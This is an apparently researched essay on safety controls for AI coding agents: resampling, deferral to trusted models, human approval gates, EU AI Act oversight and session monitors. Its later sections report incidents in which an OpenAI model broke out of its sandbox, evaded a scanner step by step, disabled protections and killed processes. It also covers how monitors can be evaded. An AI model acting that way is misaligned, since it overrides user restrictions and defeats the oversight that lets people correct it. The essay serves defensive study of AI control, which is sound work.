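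The independence assumption is often wrong too. Suppose q averages 20% because the model always proposes harm in one situation out of five and never in the others. Then all three draws are harmful in 20% of cases, and resampling doesn't help. If q is 40% in half the situations and zero in the rest, all three are harmful in 3.2% of cases. When q varies between situations, the probability that all k draws are harmful is the average of qᵏ, which is never lower than the kth power of the average q.

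*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of voting. With N attempts and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number of votes is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only about 2.6 votes. The paper also tested giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, but this didn't solve the problem. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted how people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so extra runs could correct very little.

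Different models also share errors, though to a lesser extent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

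Researchers have also tested resampling on agents' actions, and whether it helps depends on how many bad actions it repairs and how many good ones it spoils. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, expresses this as a formula. Let e be the share of flagged proposals that are wrong, r the share of those that a replacement puts right, and h the share of correct proposals that a replacement spoils. The average gain from a replacement is:

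er − (1 − e)h

The harness should replace a flagged proposal only if this gain justifies the time and resources needed to replace it. In the earlier example of a million actions, about 2% of alarms were real. If replacement repaired 90% of the harmful actions but spoiled 3% of the harmless ones, 1,000 replacements would repair 18 actions and spoil about 29. The formula gives both kinds of change the same weight, so it would count this as a net loss, but the replacements could still be worthwhile if the 18 repaired actions would have deleted live data and the 29 spoiled ones only wasted time.

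An accurate warning signal doesn't guarantee better outcomes. In one of Sethi's tests, a check based on agreement separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But using it changed none of the outcomes and took 4.32 times as many model calls as a single draw.

### Deferral to a better decision-maker

Deferral passes a decision or a step to a different model or to a person. Chow's rule treats this as abstention with a known penalty. But handing over a doubtful case helps only if the recipient will handle it better. If a model is 70% sure of its answer and the available expert is right on 60% of such cases, a rule based only on the model's confidence might hand the case over and lower the expected accuracy.

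Madras, Pitassi and Zemel addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced "learning to defer". They trained a model together with its deferral rule, so that it could adapt to the strengths and weaknesses of whoever would receive the difficult cases. The ideal rule hands a case over when:

expected loss of the other decision-maker + cost of handover < expected loss of the model

In tests, a model that learned to defer was more accurate at each deferral rate than one that learned only when to reject a case.

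Training such a rule can produce a model that never defers, as Mozannar and Sontag found with the earlier training method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). As the model learned its training examples, its loss on them approached zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the expert never seemed worth consulting. Mozannar and Sontag designed a training objective whose ideal solution is the correct deferral rule. They tested it on images in 100 categories, with simulated experts who were 94% accurate on some categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, their method beat deferral based on confidence by 1.6 percentage points on average.

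Developers use the same principle to save money. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a more expensive one takes over if the answer doesn't seem good enough. FrugalGPT used a trained scorer to judge the answers, according to *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026). That paper's own method tracks how likely the first model is to succeed as it writes, so the cascade can hand over before the model finishes a bad answer. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), the cascade hands over when answers from several small models differ in meaning. It matched or exceeded the quality of large models at 40% of their computing cost.

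A cascade's savings don't show that the answers it accepts are safe. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a deferral rule alone doesn't check how many errors each stage accepts. If the first model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the second model never receives the case.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a form of handover on agents' tool calls. They randomly chose whether each proposed call ran directly or went to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve or replace it. On retail tasks, review improved the success of an agent running on GPT-5 nano, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had an average effect close to zero, although review helped with account details.

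The benefit also varied between tools. On simulated phone tasks, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls that dealt with time and calculation raised its score by 1.8 points, but the interval included zero. Reviewing only the calls that built a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues examined many groups of calls, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. Still, an operator could use a trial like this to decide which steps to hand over.

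### When the concern is intent

When operators suspect deliberate harm, they may need to move work from a capable untrusted model to a weaker trusted one, which may do the step worse but more safely. This is the reverse of a cascade, which moves difficult work from a weak model to a stronger one.

Let D be the expected loss from the trusted model's poorer work, including any extra cost of using it. Let L be the loss from a harmful action, and let pᵤ and pₜ be the chances that the untrusted and the trusted model cause it. The operator should hand over the step if:

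D < (pᵤ − pₜ) × L

Suppose L is 100,000 and D is 2, again in units of one review. If the trusted model never causes the harm, handover is worthwhile once pᵤ exceeds 0.00002. If the trusted model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same damage by mistake, pᵤ has to exceed 0.00012. A weaker model that is more likely to misunderstand a command could make the step more dangerous, even if it would never cause harm deliberately. Handover is therefore better suited to writing an ordinary function than to repairing a production database.

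Operators can measure how well the trusted model works, but they have few or no examples of sabotage from which to estimate pᵤ. Learning to defer can't solve this part of the problem because it needs evidence about both decision-makers. The untrusted model's confidence doesn't help either, because it may be high even when the model is attempting sabotage. A separate monitor or a fixed rule therefore has to trigger the handover. For example, a rule could give the trusted model every change to access permissions.

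The trusted model also takes over the work done so far. If the untrusted model has written a misleading plan or a faulty script, the trusted model may complete the harmful step without detecting the harm. Control then normally returns to the untrusted model, which can reverse the correction on its next turn. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) notes this limit for its own interventions, which each last one turn. In its tests, constant intervention lowered an agent's score. A version that returned control after three repeated choices raised the score but led to more critical errors than the agent made alone.

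A trusted model from the same developer may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models that share a developer or a base architecture make more of the same mistakes. For unintentional mistakes, a model from another company may be the better substitute, though the operator then has to send it the project's files.

### Choosing a response

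| | Safety | Quality of work | Delay | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial with a reason | Stops the action but allows further attempts | Good if the agent finds another route | At least one more turn | One more proposal, and often another review |
| Resampling | Helps if harmful draws are occasional and the chooser recognises them | Close to the agent's usual level | Short if the draws run in parallel | About k times the cost of one proposal, plus the choice |
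| Handover to a trusted model | Helps against deliberate harm if the trusted model can do the step | Often lower | One call to a model that must first read the context | One call, possibly to a cheaper model |

For ordinary coding, it seems best to first deny a flagged action and tell the agent why. Most alarms are false, and the agent already knows the task well enough to look for another route. Drawing several proposals at every step would multiply the computation needed for harmless work, so resampling makes more sense after a flag or before a few risky kinds of action.

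Denying an action and giving a detailed reason is a poor response to suspected sabotage, because it gives the agent information and another attempt. The harness could withhold the reason and hand the step to a trusted model. If that model can't do the step well enough, the harness has to stop the task or hold the action for a person to review.

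## Approval by a person

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person allows it. In a coding agent, the harness typically shows the user a proposed command and runs it only if they approve. The gate protects the user only if they are free to refuse and understand what the command does, what it will affect and what the consequences will be.

In the case of the deleted branches, most developers would recognise that the command deletes something. To judge it, they would also need to know that the branches were on the shared server, which ones the agent had selected, and whether colleagues were still using them. A prompt that shows only the command gives them little of this information. But the user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches", which a monitor can only infer.

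*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompts gave users too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

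Frequent prompts also make refusing less practical. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky recommends giving people a visible way to refuse, ask a question, or send the decision to someone with different authority.

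### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled experiment on how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

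The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
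| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' catch rate is about 12% to 16%. The table also shows that requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise as dangerous. Some of the decline could still reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, so testers who refused 5% of dangerous commands may have recognised very few of them as dangerous.

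Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", so the 89% doesn't show how auto mode handles ambiguous ones.

The testers may have been less careful than developers would be with their own work. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have caught a second one. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

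These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for a developer about to change a live database. But that developer would have to be far more careful than the people studied to match auto mode on obviously dangerous commands.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Data from real users are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In March, it reported 93%.

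A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful request and no others would approve 99.99%. Almost all of the 3% that users refuse would then be harmless actions they didn't want for some other reason.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that users read and judge plans, while they approve many individual commands out of habit.

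Anthropic also compared harm in sessions with and without manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change in the user's workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm across a company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

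Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, people who worked on production systems may have preferred manual approval because a mistake there could do serious damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval worked as well as auto mode.

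The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 100 sessions in each involved serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode sessions. If all the harmful sessions were flagged, they would make up 6.25% of flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of flagged auto mode sessions, although harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if the systems flagged many sessions in which auto mode had already blocked the harmful action. Anthropic doesn't publish the counts needed to rule this out. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without a prompt because users' allow-rules permitted them.

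### Independent studies

Other researchers have also found that people approve many actions they should question, although the rates vary widely.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script would send data to an outside server. Players also blocked harmless commands. For instance, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of build output, which is routine.

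Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Most let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight (88%), but few let it post publicly that the user was travelling (21%). Some may have welcomed the extra help, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

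*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 volunteers in which people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests.

In the game, 34% of requests were bad, compared with 39% in Yan's simulation and 50% in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic's testers faced one planted command per session and approved it 86% of the time. They may have approved it so often partly because they had less reason to expect it, but the studies also differed in their commands, participants and instructions.

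Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how they review seven types of action. By their own account, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that wasn't significant. How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review actions, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

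Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

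Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 developers answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid more attention to riskier requests, meaning those to write, delete or gain wider privileges.

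### Why people miss dangerous requests

Psychologists and medical researchers have studied similar failures for decades. Their work suggests three causes.

The first is automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concludes that it occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. A developer who does other work while an agent runs is in this position. Each approval prompt interrupts that work, and approving is the quickest way to return to it.

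People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe and colleagues showed this by having people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these are rare.

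One explanation is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer too quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a response bias that can account for the effect in some circumstances. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Either explanation could apply to a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands in a row. But reading a command differs from searching an image, so the miss rates in these experiments don't apply directly.

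The third cause is alert fatigue, which doctors experience with software that warns them about dangerous combinations of drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts. The software produces many clinically inappropriate alerts, so many of the overrides may have been correct, as may many of the approvals behind the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. But overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors may then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

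The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

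### Designs that may help

#### Fewer and larger decisions

An operator can ask people to approve a plan or a major step instead of every command. Claude Code users appear to give plans more thought than individual commands. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, and its commands may not match. A user could approve "remove branches that we have already merged" and the agent could still select the wrong branches, so the harness still has to check the commands.

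A monitor can also reduce the number of requests by passing on only suspicious ones, which makes harmful requests more common among those the person sees. In the earlier example of a million actions, 1 in 10,000 actions was harmful, compared with 1 in 50 of those the monitor flagged. A reviewer who expects to find harmful requests has more reason to look for them. Going by the search experiments, though, reviewers would still miss many when only 1 in 50 requests is harmful.

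Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts may not help much on its own. In one version of the simulation, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, so participants received 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 54% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% among people who reviewed every action. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might still help over a working day.

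Yan also let participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. This group blocked a smaller share of such actions than people who had to decide on every action, by about 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The reason is unclear, and some participants were added to this group without random assignment. But the group felt as much in control as the others did, so feeling in control is poor evidence that people are protected.

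#### Showing the exact effect

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when a prompt includes more information. The study had four groups of 20 people, and each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
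| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the prompt combined the facts into a statement, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and showed it beside the user's instruction to send only totals. It didn't label the request as a violation, so the reviewer still had to judge whether it was one.

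Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong, and recommend linking each claim to the records behind it. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice a false summary.

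People take longer to decide when prompts are detailed. At 33 seconds each, 50 detailed prompts would take almost half an hour, about twice as long as with the short descriptions. Few developers would accept that for routine commands, so detailed prompts are practical only if there aren't many of them.

For a deletion, the software should at least list the files, branches or records that would disappear. It can often find these without running the command, by expanding the pattern or following the links from a folder. For the test folder with 614 junctions, the developer would have learned far more from a prompt that read "55,550 files, including 48,218 outside the test" than from the command.

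#### A second approver

Some organisations require two people to approve a serious action. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege, and observed that with two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. A second approver is therefore a good defence against one person who is dishonest or whose account an attacker has taken over.

A second reviewer helps less when both people are inattentive. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%. In practice, they would probably miss many of the same ones, and each might rely on the other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together, one of seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried, didn't help them find rare targets.

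A second approver is likely to be more useful if they judge the request separately and know something the first doesn't. For example, the developer who gave the agent its task knows what they wanted, while the person who runs the database knows what depends on the database.

#### Binding approval to the action

A person's approval provides no protection if the harness then runs something else. In Tsipursky's example, an employee approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. Even if the company used a face scan to confirm who approved the purchase, the employee never agreed to the new terms.

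To prevent this, the software can record the exact action it displayed and compare it with the one about to run. If the supplier, total or destination has changed, the approval is void and the software has to ask again. Tsipursky also recommends a time limit, such as five minutes for one narrowly defined action, so that an approval doesn't carry over to a later payment. The gate in Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the arguments that the person reviewed.

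A coding agent's harness sometimes has to record more than the text of the approved command. After a user approves `python3 setup.py`, the agent could edit the script before running it, and the command would still match. To detect the change, the harness would also have to record the script's contents, for example as a cryptographic fingerprint. If a command deletes every branch that fits a pattern, the harness should tie the approval to the branches that the user saw, because the pattern may match others by the time the command runs.

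Binding only guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs. It does nothing for a person who approves without reading.

#### Testing the reviewers

An operator can test whether a gate works as Anthropic did in its experiment, by showing reviewers requests that contain a serious error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes such a test, with software blocking the action before it can have any effect. It also suggests measuring how long people take to approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. If people approve every request without checking it, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy specifies.

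Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, and only one helped people find more rare targets. It added short periods with frequent targets and feedback on the answers, but it also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image. Planted errors therefore seem more dependable for measuring a gate than for improving it.

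### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some AI systems, European law will require human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

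- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

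High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database. It might be if, for example, its provider intended it to serve as a safety component in managing an electricity supply.

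These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act originally set these dates as August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them.

Once Article 14 applies, a provider will have difficulty showing effective oversight with an approval button alone. The reviewer must be able to understand the system and guard against automation bias, so an approval step that misses 86% of obvious dangers would be hard to defend.

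### Where a person should still decide

Even Anthropic recommends keeping human review for some actions. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved each action by hand, and that the mode couldn't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In its August announcement, Anthropic still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

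This advice doesn't contradict the experiment, because people there worked through a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas someone can set aside time to decide on a change to a production database separately. But the advice depends on that person being careful, and no study described here measured how many errors people catch when they review a decision this way. The testers caught only about 17% of errors even early in their sessions, so asking people less often is unlikely to be enough unless they also get better information.

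The best argument for having a person approve actions is that some approval decisions depend on facts that only people have. Auto mode's main weakness is judging what the user has agreed to, and a user could settle many such cases immediately if shown a specific prompt, such as "Delete these 12 branches from the shared server?" Anthropic's experiment provides little evidence about this, because the planted commands were dangerous regardless of what the tester wanted.

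People also have to decide which losses are acceptable. Taking a service offline for an hour may be the right way to repair it. A monitor can estimate the damage this would do but can't take responsibility for it, so someone responsible for the customers has to make the choice.

It therefore seems best to use both a monitor and a person at a high-stakes gate. The monitor can stop commands that are dangerous in any context, and the person can judge whether the remaining ones are what they wanted. The operator should regularly plant test errors, since people may relax once they know a monitor has already checked a request.

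For a few actions, the person can carry out the action instead of just approving it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the item manually. This takes longer than clicking "yes", but it makes the person look at the item before deleting it.

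## Harm spread over many actions, and actions the check never sees

The approval prompts in the previous section each covered one action, and most automatic checks also judge one tool call at a time. Even if every verdict is right, harm can still occur, because several acceptable steps may combine into something nobody would have approved, or an action may run where no monitor reviews it.

### Acceptable steps, harmful sequence

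Suppose an agent is updating a company's public help pages. It exports a table of customer orders to test a chart, saves the export in the project folder, tidies the folder, and publishes the folder to the website. Each step is routine for developers, but together the steps put customers' orders on the internet. A reviewer who saw only the last command would think the agent was publishing help pages.

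A stricter threshold for each action wouldn't solve this. Chow's rule already works for many small, separate risks, because their expected losses add up. But the loss in the example comes from the combination of actions, so an operator who considers the export by itself has almost no loss to put into the formula.

A monitor can in principle stop such a sequence, as Schneider's rule against sending after reading shows. The monitors in Claude Code and Codex also receive earlier tool calls, but they use them only to decide whether the pending call may run. A trajectory-level monitor instead judges what the agent is working towards across the whole sequence.

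Such a monitor can also combine evidence that is too weak to act on at any single step. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of odd step is twice as likely in a harmful task as in a harmless one. One odd step raises the probability of harm only from 0.01% to 0.02%. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9%. Fourteen raise it to about 62%. Assuming independence overstates the evidence, because one innocent cause, such as a broken test environment, can produce a long run of odd steps.

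The monitor also has to choose when to intervene. In the help-page example, it can wait until the publication step, because nothing harmful happens before then. But when an agent deletes a colleague's files one at a time, every deletion does harm. The monitor has little evidence after two deletions, but waiting for fifty means losing fifty files.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that a limited group of the company's staff used in the first half of 2026. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

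In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. The user told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed them. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

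In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then took a series of steps chosen to avoid triggering the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

This model wrote, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that read either would have had plain evidence, but one like Anthropic's, which reads neither, would have had to infer the purpose from the calls. A scanner that judges each attempt separately can't take the earlier refusal into account, but a monitor with the full record should treat a refusal followed by new attempts at the same goal as suspicious, even if every new attempt passes.

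OpenAI paused access to the model after these incidents. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model further, partly because it had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of the activity in their sessions. Finally, it added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue.

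Pausing a whole session disrupts more work than refusing one call, but it suits this problem better because by the time a sequence looks harmful, the next call may be harmless and refusing it would achieve nothing. The user still has to make a good decision after the pause. A rare alert with a record of the session gives them a better chance of doing so than a stream of routine prompts, but only while false alarms stay rare. OpenAI calls its first version deliberately conservative. It has since tuned the system to interrupt less and says this did not weaken the safeguards.

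#### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, so nobody can calculate a catch rate or an interval around it. The cases came from the same failures that had prompted the company to build the safeguards, which makes them easier to catch than new ones. The model also didn't always attempt the same misbehaviour on the second run, because of randomness and because the environments were imperfectly reconstructed.

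OpenAI also decided for itself which misses were serious, and its three examples show how much that judgment matters. In the first, the model started a second Codex session with protections switched off, although the task didn't need that. In the second, it noticed that a machine was missing and began trying to log in to other running machines without a good reason. It got into the ones that belonged to its user, but not those that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

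The last two did little damage partly because something other than the monitor stopped them. It is reasonable to grade an incident afterwards by the damage it did, but a pre-execution check has to grade a command by what it would do if it worked. By that standard, killing every process on a machine where other jobs may be running is not obviously minor.

### Reviewing a session after it ends

OpenAI already had a monitor that reviewed whole trajectories, but only after each session had ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI used in March 2026 for the coding agents its own staff rely on. GPT-5.4 Thinking received the full conversation, including the agent's hidden reasoning and the results of its tool calls. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious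 cases to people.

Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, fewer than 1 trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. There were about seven of these alerts a day, few enough for a security team to read each one properly.

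The monitor raised no top-level alerts in 20 million trajectories, so conduct that it would recognise and rate at that level probably occurs in fewer than about 1 in 7 million. This limit doesn't cover conduct that the monitor misses or rates lower, and Tarre reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had reported separately, but conduct that a busy employee notices is probably also easy for a monitor to detect.

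#### What late review can prevent

A late review can't stop the first harm, but it can often limit what follows. For example, staff can replace an exposed password before anyone uses it, or remove an agent's faulty script from a project before the script runs. A late review can also prevent later incidents. In one case that Tarre describes, the system denied an agent access, and the agent tried several ways around the restriction, again in steps that looked harmless separately, before it settled on an approach that complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

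Removing something an agent has published may not undo the release, because other people may already have copied it. OpenAI quickly closed a submission that its long-running model had made on GitHub, but several participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. The leaked material was a useful training method, so the other participants benefited, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer list.

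The delay also grows with session length. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a review that starts after the session may come eight and a half hours later. OpenAI expects its long-running models to work for days or weeks, so a monitor that runs only at the end could leave a problem undetected for that long.

Besides its low cost, reviewing a session after it ends lets the reviewer see how it turned out, which helps distinguish an odd but harmless detour from the first steps of something worse. A monitor that works during the session can respond sooner but has less of this evidence. OpenAI recognised this trade-off and said in March that faster reviews could eventually lead to checks before actions run.

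### Monitoring while the model works

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a faster monitoring system for its research, where it trains and tests new models. The first stage uses activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything concerning to automated investigators, which examine tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, using more computation at each stage. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

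OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags such activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

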